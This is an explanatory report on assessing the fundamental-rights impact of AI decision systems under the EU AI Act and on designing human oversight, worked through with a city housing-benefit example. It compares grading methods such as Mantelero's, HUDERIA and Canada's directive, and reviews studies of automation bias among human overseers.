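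Exposure depends just as much on the choice of group. Suppose the software fails on every application from the city's forty foster families. Exposure would be low among all 10,000 applicants but very high among foster families. Mantelero and colleagues measure exposure against the people the system may affect, not the whole population, but this doesn't settle how finely to divide those people. A team should name its groups before it grades anything, so that it cannot make a harm look rare by choosing a larger group afterwards.

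Evidence of how likely a violation is can come from the system's own records, from simulations, and from what happened elsewhere. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, includes the case of SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to find possible benefit fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. A city that plans to search applicants' records in a similar way would need to explain what it does differently before calling a violation unlikely.

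To judge gravity, the assessor relies more on legal analysis. Mantelero and colleagues name three factors: how intensely the measure interferes with the right, the consequences of the violation, and how long it lasts. For example, courts would treat a year without a benefit as more serious than a week's delay in paying it, although both affect the same right.

### Limits that the law allows

Some interference with rights is lawful, but in Mantelero's method the team grades the harm to each right before considering whether anything justifies it. If the law requires a feature that limits a right, the team may accept the resulting risk as far as the system meets the legal requirements. If two rights conflict, the team weighs them against each other.

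One of the Catalan cases was a platform that analyses how students learn. The team found some effect on privacy and data protection but accepted it because of the benefits for the right to education, and left the grade for privacy unchanged. Readers can therefore see how much privacy the students lose and judge whether the benefit is worth it. If the team had weighed the benefit first, it might have recorded a low risk to privacy, and nobody would have looked for a less intrusive way to run the platform.

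The justification must still meet the test in Article 52 of the Charter, so a benefit for education does not excuse collecting data the platform does not need.

### Why a total would mislead

The Catalan model does not give systems an overall score, although one would be convenient for a manager choosing between two systems. Mantelero (2024) rejected such scores in the article on which the model builds. A low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression do not average out to a medium impact on rights, because each right protects something different, often for different people. Handling one person's bank statements carefully does not make up for another person losing her home.

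Adding up risk levels across rights can hide a very high risk to one of them. Suppose an organisation scores the four levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) and adds up the scores for eight rights. A system with a very high risk to one right and low risks to the other seven scores 4 + 7 = 11. Another, with medium risks to three rights and low risks to five, scores 6 + 5 = 11. The totals are equal, although the first system may leave families homeless and the second may only cause extra costs and stress. The average is about 1.4 for both, which is close to "low". An organisation could also lower its average by adding rights that its system barely affects.

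The numbers would also make the levels look more precise than they are. "High" is worse than "low", but the definitions give no basis for calling it three times as bad.

Gasiola and colleagues are more open to measurement. They think quantification is compatible with fundamental rights if the analysis puts severity first, so that a small probability cannot easily cancel out a grave harm. They worry that an organisation free to choose its own method will choose one that gives a low result, which they call "risk hacking". Verbal grades can be manipulated as easily as numerical ones, because a team can pick "medium" as readily as 2. Recording the counts behind each grade helps. The city's counts of 120 and 80 wrong refusals are useful because another person can check them and each covers a single harm.

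Even within a single right, combining two levels loses information, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same grade. Readers can tell them apart if the record includes all four components as well as the final grade.

### Measures and the second grading

In the second grading, the team reassesses each component to see what the measures have changed. If the result is still unacceptable, it adds measures or changes the system and grades again. Mantelero and colleagues argue that an organisation can show it has dealt with a risk only by comparing the grades before and after. A list of measures could include some that do nothing.

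FRA found that many providers focus on human oversight to reduce risks. The agency concludes that oversight is "not a blanket solution", because overseers may rely too much on the output or miss mistakes, and that organisations also need other measures. It describes the general approach to reducing risks as fragmented and not proven to work, and asks the Commission and member states to fund tests.

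Mantelero's components make it easier to see which parts of a risk oversight can reduce. A caseworker who catches wrong refusals makes the harm less probable. A refusal she misses harms the family just as much as it would have without her review, so gravity stays the same. A caseworker who reopens a disputed case within days reduces effort, because the family can get the refusal reversed more easily. An assessor should therefore write beside each measure which component it changes and what the evidence is. If the assessor writes only "human oversight", the second grade should be the same as the first.

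Changes outside the software can also require a new grading. A rise in rents, for example, could leave tenants with less time before they lose their homes.

### How the Catalan authority applies the method

APDCAT presented its model to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025, together with four cases from the organisations that took part. The cases covered predicting which students may drop out, decisions about staff, cancer treatment based on medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. Each case went through an internal analysis, usually by the data protection officer, then a discussion with a FRIA expert, a group discussion with specialists from the other organisations, and a final internal review.

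Mantelero and colleagues report that people with suitable experience can complete a first round, including measures and regrading, in two or three meetings of three hours each. This is good evidence against the complaint that a FRIA is an unbearable burden, but weaker evidence that the results are right, because the participants had an expert at hand, nobody graded the same system independently for comparison, and confidentiality kept some cases out of the report. Mantelero and colleagues also say that the assessment is not a job for laypeople, and a small town that attempts its first FRIA alone will probably need more time or produce a worse assessment.

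*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes free software that the authority released on 7 October 2026 and that follows the model. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and has six steps. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, rates each right on the four components and enters measures to reduce the risk, and the program then recalculates the remaining risk. The user can go back at any point without losing data and export the result as a PDF or Word file. The program sends nothing over the internet, which matters to a city entering details of its weaknesses.

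The software combines the levels the same way each time, so a team cannot apply the tables loosely when it dislikes a result. But the software cannot check whether a team answered "low" honestly. APDCAT states that the results depend on what the organisation enters and that the organisation remains responsible for them.

### The Commission's draft template

Deployers who must carry out a FRIA will have to use a prescribed form. The European Commission's AI Office developed the draft questionnaire of 16 November 2026 with input from FRA, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). The draft explanatory notice covers how the deployer's assessment relates to the provider's duties, which matters in practice to a city that knows little about the software it bought.

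Anyone may comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to test it on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers who must carry out a FRIA will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission plans an online version for them to fill in on its information platform for the AI Act.

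ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the Commission was developing the template. A consultation on a complete draft partly meets this request, although a form's structure is harder to change than its wording.

The draft follows Article 27(1), so it covers oversight separately from the risks, much as ALTAI does. The city can connect the two in its answer on oversight by naming each right that the caseworkers' review is meant to protect and giving the risk grade for that right before and after the review. It can grade the risks with Mantelero's method and then copy the results into the Commission's form.

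### Affected people and two other methods

Likelihood and severity are difficult to judge without hearing from the people affected. A benefits manager may consider a two-month delay an inconvenience, while a claimant knows that her landlord will give her notice after one month. Mantelero and colleagues say that involving those affected can help, and part of their questionnaire covers whom to involve. Article 27 of the AI Act does not oblige deployers to consult anyone, though a recital suggests that they could involve representatives of the affected groups. Mantelero considers this a weak basis for participation. CECU wants deployers to carry out FRIAs in close collaboration with affected people.

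CECU has the stronger argument when the system makes decisions about people with little power, but collaboration has its own risks. A tenants' association may represent established tenants better than newcomers, who receive most of the wrong refusals. The city should involve people from the groups with the worst error rates, pay them for their time, and record where they disagreed with a grade. Otherwise it may use their attendance as proof that they approved.

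The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) together with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities. The guide has five phases and a questionnaire, but ECNL warns against treating the work as a checklist. ECNL sees the FRIA as a way to organise a discussion about harm, and insists that the result must inform the decision to deploy the system instead of justifying it afterwards. The guide complements Mantelero's method, which is more precise about how to grade a risk, by addressing what an organisation does with the grade. ECNL's position implies that a city cannot first sign the contract and then rely on oversight by caseworkers to make up for whatever the assessment finds.

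The Council of Europe's method is called HUDERIA. A Council committee adopted it in November 2024 as voluntary guidance, and it covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its four parts are an analysis of the context, a process for involving the people concerned, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. Participation is a separate part of HUDERIA, whereas in the Catalan model it is a section of the opening questionnaire.

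HUDERIA's definition of severity is close to Mantelero's. It covers the scale of a harm (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it is reversible, and treats probability separately. But HUDERIA counts scope as part of severity, while Mantelero counts exposure towards likelihood, and this difference is important. A harm to forty foster families might look less severe under HUDERIA, or less likely under Mantelero's method, because the families are few. Neither method protects small groups unless the assessor grades those groups separately.

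HUDERIA also ranks measures in order of preference: avoiding the harm, reducing it, restoring the person's situation, and compensating them. A caseworker's review of wrong refusals mostly reduces harm, so the city would first have to consider whether it could avoid the harm, for example by using the software only to recommend grants.

### Grading the housing benefit system

The city grades three rights. It first assumes that the caseworkers catch no errors, so that the first grades describe the software alone. When two levels differ, it uses the higher one, which is simpler than using the coloured tables and errs on the side of caution.

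In the social assistance case, the harm is that an entitled household receives no benefit. Exposure is medium because only the 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants whom the system recommends refusing can suffer this harm. One in ten of these recommendations is wrong, so the harm may occur, and its probability is also medium. Gravity is high because the household cannot pay its rent. The effort needed to undo the harm is high because a later payment does not remove the debts and the stress. A tenants' association might argue that this effort is very high, since a family may never get the same home back. The city records this objection next to its grade.

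**Non-discrimination.** The affected group is applicants born abroad. The system already wrongly recommends refusal six times as often for them as for others, so probability is very high, and therefore likelihood is too. Gravity is high because the disadvantage concerns a basic need. Effort is also high because a single applicant cannot see the pattern and would struggle to challenge it.

**Effective remedy.** Suppose the refusal letter gives no specific reason, and an appeal takes five months, during which the city pays nothing. This affects everyone the city refuses, even correctly, because they all have the right to challenge the decision. Probability and exposure are very high. Gravity and effort are high because a household may lose its home before anyone hears its appeal.

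The city first considers the caseworkers' review. Even if caseworkers caught half of the wrong refusals in each group, sparing 100 households a serious harm, all three grades would stay the same. Households still wrongly refused would suffer as much as before, the gap between the groups would remain, and the letter would still be useless for an appeal. A rule that gave more weight to likelihood might lower the first grade, but not the other two.

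The city therefore has the supplier correct how the software reads foreign payslips. A new test finds 24 wrong recommendations among the 2,000 applicants born abroad, down from 120. That is a rate of 1.2%, against 1% for everyone else, and a gap that small could be chance. The city also has a caseworker phone each household before a refusal takes effect, gives the specific reason in the refusal letter, and pays the rent provisionally while a dispute is open. Some of these payments will go to people who turn out not to be entitled to them.

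| Right | Before: likelihood / severity | Result | After: likelihood / severity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social assistance | Medium / high | High | Medium / medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Very high / high | Very high | Medium / high | High |
| Effective remedy | Very high / high | Very high | Medium / medium | Medium |

For social assistance, likelihood remains medium even though errors fall from 200 to 104 after the correction, and to 52 if caseworkers catch half of those. The scale is too coarse to show the improvement, which is another reason to keep the counts in the record. Severity falls because a household that disputes a refusal can now stay in its home while the city reviews the decision.

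The risk to non-discrimination is still high because no measure makes discrimination less serious when it occurs. The city should not average this with the two medium results and call the system acceptable. The very high grade stands until the supplier's correction passes its test, and the city should suspend the recommendations to refuse until then. Once the correction passes, the city can justify using the system only if it keeps comparing the groups and has decided beforehand what gap between them would make it stop. It must also repeat this grading before accepting a retrained version of the software.

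## Choosing an oversight arrangement that fits the right at risk

The city's grades help it decide how much protection each right needs. It still has to decide who will provide that protection, when in the procedure, and with what powers.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose choosing the type of oversight by risk, which combines a system's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. High risk calls for human-in-command oversight, medium and medium-high risk for human-in-the-loop, and lower risk for human-on-the-loop. Software that recommends bank loans would need a loan officer with the final say, while software that schedules hospital appointments could run by itself as long as staff watch for anomalies.

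They illustrate the scheme with three examples but do not test it, and they treat the three forms as successive levels. In ALTAI's terms, a loan officer who decides every application is in the loop, whatever other oversight the bank has. More importantly, the scheme assigns one form of oversight to the whole system. The housing software strongly influences decisions with serious consequences, so it would need a person with final authority. That person could stop an entitled family from being refused, but would probably not notice that most wrong refusals go to people born abroad.

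### Four questions about each right

An assessor can make more progress by considering each right separately and asking what the harm looks like, whether it is visible in a single file or only in totals across many files, whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly someone must act.

If the harm shows in a single file, a person who reads files can catch it. If it shows only in totals, the overseer needs statistics and power over the whole system. Oversight has to come before the decision takes effect if the harm is irreversible, but can come afterwards if the harm can be corrected. When harm comes quickly, the person handling the case needs the power to act, because a caseworker who must wait two weeks for a manager's signature cannot help a tenant whose rent is due on Friday.

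The table takes its liberty example from policing because housing benefit does not threaten anyone's liberty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes a policing case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

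| Right and harm | Where the harm shows | Can anyone undo it, and how fast must someone act? | Oversight and powers | Stopping rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination: the system wrongly recommends refusing people born abroad more often | Only in totals | The city can reverse single refusals, but the pattern continues until someone changes the system. Act within a quarter. | On the loop and in command: a manager compares error rates by group and can suspend the recommendations. | Suspend recommended refusals when errors in the group reach a number fixed in advance. |
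| Effective remedy: a household cannot understand or challenge a refusal in time | In the letter, and in how long disputes take | A late success does not bring back a lost home. Act before the landlord can evict. | In the loop after a complaint: a second caseworker can reverse the refusal and order provisional payments. | Send no further refusals while disputes wait longer than the promised time. |
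| Privacy: the software takes in more personal data than it needs | In the system's design and access records | Nobody can make people forget what they have read. Act before collection, and within hours of a leak. | In command: the head of housing, with the data protection officer's advice, can remove a type of data. | Stop collecting any data whose purpose nobody can justify. |
| Liberty: police detain someone because of a wrong score or match | In the single case | Nobody can give back the time. Act before detention, or within minutes. | In the loop: an officer checks independent evidence and can refuse to detain. | Detain nobody on the output alone. Suspend the tool after a wrongful detention until someone finds the cause. |
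| Social assistance: an entitled household receives no money | In the single file, if the documents are there | The city can pay arrears but cannot undo an eviction. Act before the next rent is due. | In the loop: a caseworker reads the file, phones the household and can grant the benefit. | Let no refusal take effect unread. Pay provisionally if the queue grows too long. |

The rows can conflict. The manager needs to know where applicants were born, but caseworkers mostly do not, and showing them this information may encourage the discrimination the city wants to prevent. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends hiding sensitive data that reviewers do not need. The city can keep country of birth off the caseworkers' screen and give it only to the person who compiles the totals, although caseworkers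 will still be able to infer a good deal about an applicant's origins from documents such as a foreign payslip.

### Why reading files cannot reveal the pattern

If six caseworkers split the 2,000 recommended refusals equally, each would read about 333 files a year. Before the supplier's correction, each would have seen about 20 wrong refusals of people born abroad and 13 of other people, spread over many months among 300 correct refusals.

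Even if a caseworker caught and tallied every error, she could not conclude from the tally that the system discriminates. She would also need to know how many people in each group applied, which the files on her desk don't show. People born abroad account for three fifths of the errors but submit only a fifth of the applications, so their error rate is six times as high as everyone else's. If they submitted three fifths of the applications, the same errors would mean equal rates.

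She needs to compare the refusals with files she never opens. Suppose the software recommends a grant despite a missing payslip when the rest of the applicant's work history resembles those it has processed before, and recommends refusal when it does not. Each refusal may be defensible under the rule on incomplete documents, but the treatment is unfair because the software is lenient towards other applicants with the same gap, whose files are among the 8,000 recommended grants.

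So the manager who sees the totals must do this part of the work and have the power to act on them. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, lacked this kind of oversight in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

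The city also needs a number for its stopping rule. About 500 people born abroad apply each quarter, so at the 1.2% error rate in the supplier's latest test, the city should expect six wrong recommendations among them. It could suspend recommended refusals when errors reach ten in a quarter. Chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly every three years. If the old error rate of 6% returned, the city should expect 30 errors a quarter, and the count would probably reach ten even if caseworkers noticed only half of them. A monthly rule would react sooner, but with only about two expected errors a month, it would be much harder to tell a real problem from chance.

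### What to ask about the four conditions

An arrangement that looks right in the table can still fail because of the overseer. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions), which the assessor can use to examine each overseer. Effectiveness is a matter of degree in their account, so the assessor should judge whether the overseer meets each condition well enough for the right at stake.

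To check causal power, the assessor should ask whether a caseworker can grant the benefit without a manager's approval, what happens to the payment once she does, and how often managers reverse her decisions. Formal authority is a poor guide to causal power. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

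To check epistemic access, or what the overseer knows, the assessor should sit at a caseworker's desk and see whether the screen shows the original payslip or only the figure the software read from it, and whether it shows which document led to the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues point out that the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act include understanding the output but not the input. Most of the housing software's problems start with the input. The caseworker also needs facts that the software never had. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The simplest way for the city to do this is to phone the household.

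To assess self-control, the assessor could ask how many files a caseworker reads in one sitting, what else she has to do at the same time, and whether she sees the recommendation before she has formed a view. Sterz and colleagues discuss letting overseers decide before they see the output, which may keep it from influencing how they read the evidence. This is difficult for the city, because a caseworker whose queue contains only recommended refusals knows the recommendation before she opens the file. Mixing in 200 recommended grants would help a little, though ten of every eleven files would still be recommended refusals.

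Assessors cannot directly inspect the last condition, fitting intentions, but they can find out what the office rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices. The EDPS writes that staff processed many notices without proper review because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. The city should therefore ask whether upholding a refusal improves a caseworker's appraisal or her team's budget.

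### Selecting, training and protecting overseers

The city should choose caseworkers who know the benefit rules well and have handled difficult files without the software, because that experience helps them recognise a wrong recommendation. The city should avoid anyone whose other duties conflict with the oversight role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to find the best candidates and also prevent unfairness in the hiring software. The official who has to keep housing benefit within its budget would have a similar conflict.

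Training should cover the system's known mistakes. The EDPS recommends exercises based on these failures, instruction on automation bias, and a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. The city's supplier retrains the software twice a year, so a caseworker who learned in January to distrust its reading of Romanian payslips may be watching for the wrong problem by August. The EDPS also suggests periodically testing staff without the system, which would show whether they can still decide a case themselves.

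Some researchers want training to develop moral judgement as well. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports three pilots from 2024, with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 participants at a research workshop and 15 university students. Participants considered an AI tool, wrote recommendations by hand and selected one. They took turns reading their choices aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. Each person then chose someone else's recommendation. The Milan session lasted four hours instead of ninety minutes, and small groups there also agreed on a shortlist and had to consider isolated views as well as popular ones.

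The employees rated the exercise an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and the company used the exercise's results in developing its tool. The workshop participants, who discussed a fictional university's tutoring software, relied more on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which suggests the exercise works best on a system people actually use. But Crafa and Scantamburlo did not measure whether anyone became better at overseeing AI, and the participants were not reviewing decisions about individuals. Some Milan employees also worried about speaking in front of their superiors.

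The city could hold such a session once a year, with tenants but without managers, to discuss how a wrong refusal affects a household. It should not count the session as practice in finding errors.

For working conditions, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions. These conditions are easy to abandon when applications pile up, so the city's rule should require provisional payments to waiting households whenever the queue exceeds the quota, rather than requiring caseworkers to read faster.

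Overseers also need protection from reprisal. The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt a whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without adverse consequences for themselves. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), an opinion article, describes companies that dismiss experienced staff and later rehire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors know the work, but a manager who dislikes their overrides can let their contracts end. The city should give the role to permanent staff and put the protection in writing.

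Small administrative burdens can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who must file a report after each override may follow an output she knows is wrong. The city can avoid this by requiring a short written reason for every decision, whether the caseworker follows the recommendation or overrides it. It should record how often each caseworker overrides, since it needs the figures to test the review, but a target for more or fewer overrides would give caseworkers a reason to decide cases to meet the target.

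### The applicant's route to a person

Applicants still need a way to reach someone after a decision, even if a person reviewed it beforehand. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes "human intervention", the review a person can obtain after a solely automated significant decision, from "human involvement" in making the decision. The later review must be able to change the result. In *Human review*, the ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions.

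For the city, independence means at least having a different caseworker handle the dispute. The refusal letter should name a person or a small team, give a direct telephone number, and offer an interpreter. An online form would be cheaper, but it would suit people with simple cases and good language skills, and many wrongly refused applicants have neither. The city should also pass the results of disputes to the manager who monitors the system, so that each household doesn't have to discover the same fault.

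### Canada's rule, and two schemes without one

The city has to choose an arrangement through its own reasoning, whereas Canada's federal government uses a score to set the minimum. Its departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is a questionnaire. The current version has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a project gets at least 80% of the points for measures, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage puts the project on one of four levels.

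The level then determines what people must do. These are the requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Human role in decisions | Training | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | As for level I | Documentation on the system | None |
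| III | 51–75% | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision. | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | As for level III | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada later amended the directive, on 24 June 2025, to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between levels II and III. It proposed that people be able to override the system at every level, and that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems.

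A strength of the Canadian approach is that departments cannot avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers systems that assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies only if the decision is "solely" automated. Canadian departments must also publish their assessments, and Government of Canada guidance from 2025 requires peer review at levels II to IV.

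The scoring is less convincing for fundamental rights. Questions about impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and more, contribute at most 52 of the 169 points, while questions about data contribute up to 55. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach only 31%. This puts it at level II, where no person has to take part in the decision. A real system with such grave effects would also score points in other areas, but the total can still understate a grave harm.

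The deduction can have the same effect. A project with 99 risk points scores 59%, which puts it at level III. With enough points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards, it drops to just under 50% and level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Those measures may be excellent, but they do none of what a caseworker does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk lowers the score.

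The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists explanations, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the challenges of the government's own scheme.

If the city followed the level III rule, caseworkers would have to make the final decision on all 10,000 applications. At ten minutes for each recommended grant, the 8,000 grants alone would take 1,333 hours. This would remove the doubt about whether unreviewed grants comply with Article 22, but caseworkers would spend nearly as much time on people who receive money as on people who do not.

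The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment has no such score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 as a discussion guide. A team uses it to discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and rules go into it, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights it affects. In the third part, the team has to settle the role of people in the decision through discussion. This suits a city that wants a different arrangement for each right, although a team under pressure can find reasons to justify whatever it has already bought.

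Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that the government launched in 2022, focuses on evidence. Human agency and oversight is one of its eleven principles. Companies support their claims about oversight with documents, while the toolkit's technical tests cover areas such as fairness and robustness. AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not specify how much human involvement a system needs, so the city could use it to document an oversight arrangement but not to choose one.

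### How many hours the city needs

When the city answered ALTAI's questions, it allowed 30 minutes to review each recommended refusal. After grading the rights, it added the phone call and the specific reasons in the letter, which together take another 15 minutes. At 45 minutes each, 2,000 refusals need 1,500 hours a year. The city has six caseworkers with 200 hours each for this work, or 1,200 hours in total. The supplier's correction eliminates 96 wrong refusals and saves 72 hours, which still leaves the city 228 hours short.

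| Choice | Hours | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read every refusal for 45 minutes | 1,500 | The city needs 300 more hours. |
| Cut the time to 36 minutes | 1,200 | Most of the time for the phone call and the written reasons goes. |
| Read 1,600 refusals and leave 400 unread | 1,200 | About 22 of the 400 would be wrong even after the correction, and all 400 would be solely automated. |
| Give 800 simple files 20 minutes and the other 1,200 files 45 | 1,167 | Everything depends on who decides which files are simple. |

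The fourth choice is the most tempting. If the applicant's own declared income exceeds the limit, five minutes may be enough to read the file, plus the usual 15 for the call and the reasons. The city should sort files by a fixed rule like this one, not by the software's confidence score, because a system that misreads a foreign payslip may still give its result a high score.

But these figures don't include a check on the caseworkers. The EDPS wants more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects, which would double the 1,500 hours to 3,000. Having a second person read a random tenth of the refusals would take only 150 hours. Reviewing the 200 recommended grants mixed into the queue takes another 150 hours and also follows the EDPS's advice to sample favourable outcomes. With these 300 hours and 20 hours of practice for each caseworker, the full arrangement needs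 ten caseworkers and 2,000 hours, not counting time spent on disputes.

If the city cannot find four more people, it should use the software for only 6,000 applications a year, which is as many as six people can oversee. It should choose these at random and send the other 4,000 through the ordinary procedure. The savings will be smaller than the supplier promised. The manager must also lower the threshold for suspending the recommendations from ten errors a quarter to seven, because only 300 people born abroad will then go through the system each quarter.

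## How overseers fail to protect rights

With ten caseworkers and 2,000 hours a year, the city could read every recommended refusal properly, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone would be protected. Researchers who have studied people working with AI in hiring, lending, benefits advice and child protection disagree about how readily overseers follow a system's advice. One large experiment suggests that people can ignore much of the advice and still adopt its bias.

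### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

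First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and decided how much borrowed money to return, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" kind left both out, which lowered accuracy from just over 91% to just under 85%.

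Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from the fair system, the generic system or neither. All of them could see the applicants' gender and nationality. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

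This happened even though they followed the advice only weakly. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. This suggests that an on-screen warning may not be enough to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias.

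EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but the second needs some care because the researchers compared professionals who had AI advice with professionals who had none, not with the generic system deciding alone. That system strongly favoured men, and the professionals followed it only slightly more often than chance, so they probably reduced its bias considerably. An organisation that removed the overseers and kept the system might have discriminated more.

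The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the studies used a number-adding task in place of a real job, and the professionals could not phone an applicant or ask for another document.

### How strongly people defer

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. They analysed the choices of 528 people, recruited online in the United States, who had four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic; all four had equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who were paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

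Without advice from a simulated AI, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured them about 90% of the time; the figure was about 91% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder and more realistic, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

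The two experiments' results probably differ so much because the participants had different stakes. In the American study, following the AI did not lower the quality of the selection, since the candidates were equally good, and everyone received the same pay. People in a hurry used the advice as a tie-breaker. The European professionals had money at stake and their own views about what makes a good applicant.

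*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In the four that did not, experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Where studies of that kind did find the bias, it was much weaker than among online workers with no stake in the outcome. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public's. Nobody's rights depended on the answers, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection, but it is still a reason not to apply results from online volunteers directly to trained staff.

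Trained staff still defer, though. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to the city's situation. In it, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a chatbot beside every question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

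Good suggestions helped a great deal, and caseworkers whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% of the answers right. But on the easiest questions, which caseworkers answered best when working alone, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers also ignored some good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly, compared with 22% in the control group.

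So a person can trust a system too much and too little on the same day, and telling caseworkers to be more sceptical may only replace one error with the other. The averages also hide errors that matter for rights. Even the worst chatbots, which were between 53% and 73% accurate, raised caseworkers' overall score to 57%, but a client could still receive a wrong answer to an easy question that the caseworker would have got right alone.

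These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide their claims. They had four years' experience on average, but only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Gosciak and colleagues kept the 37% of caseworkers who failed an attention check in the main results because caseworkers' attention is also divided in real offices.

### Overrides that add the overseer's own bias

Frequent departures from a system's output can reflect an overseer's prejudice rather than independent judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI when it supported what they already believed. In one such experiment, published in 2023, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not generally defer to the prediction, but they tended to accept it when it predicted poor performance by a teacher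 from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, which researchers call selective adherence, appeared whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

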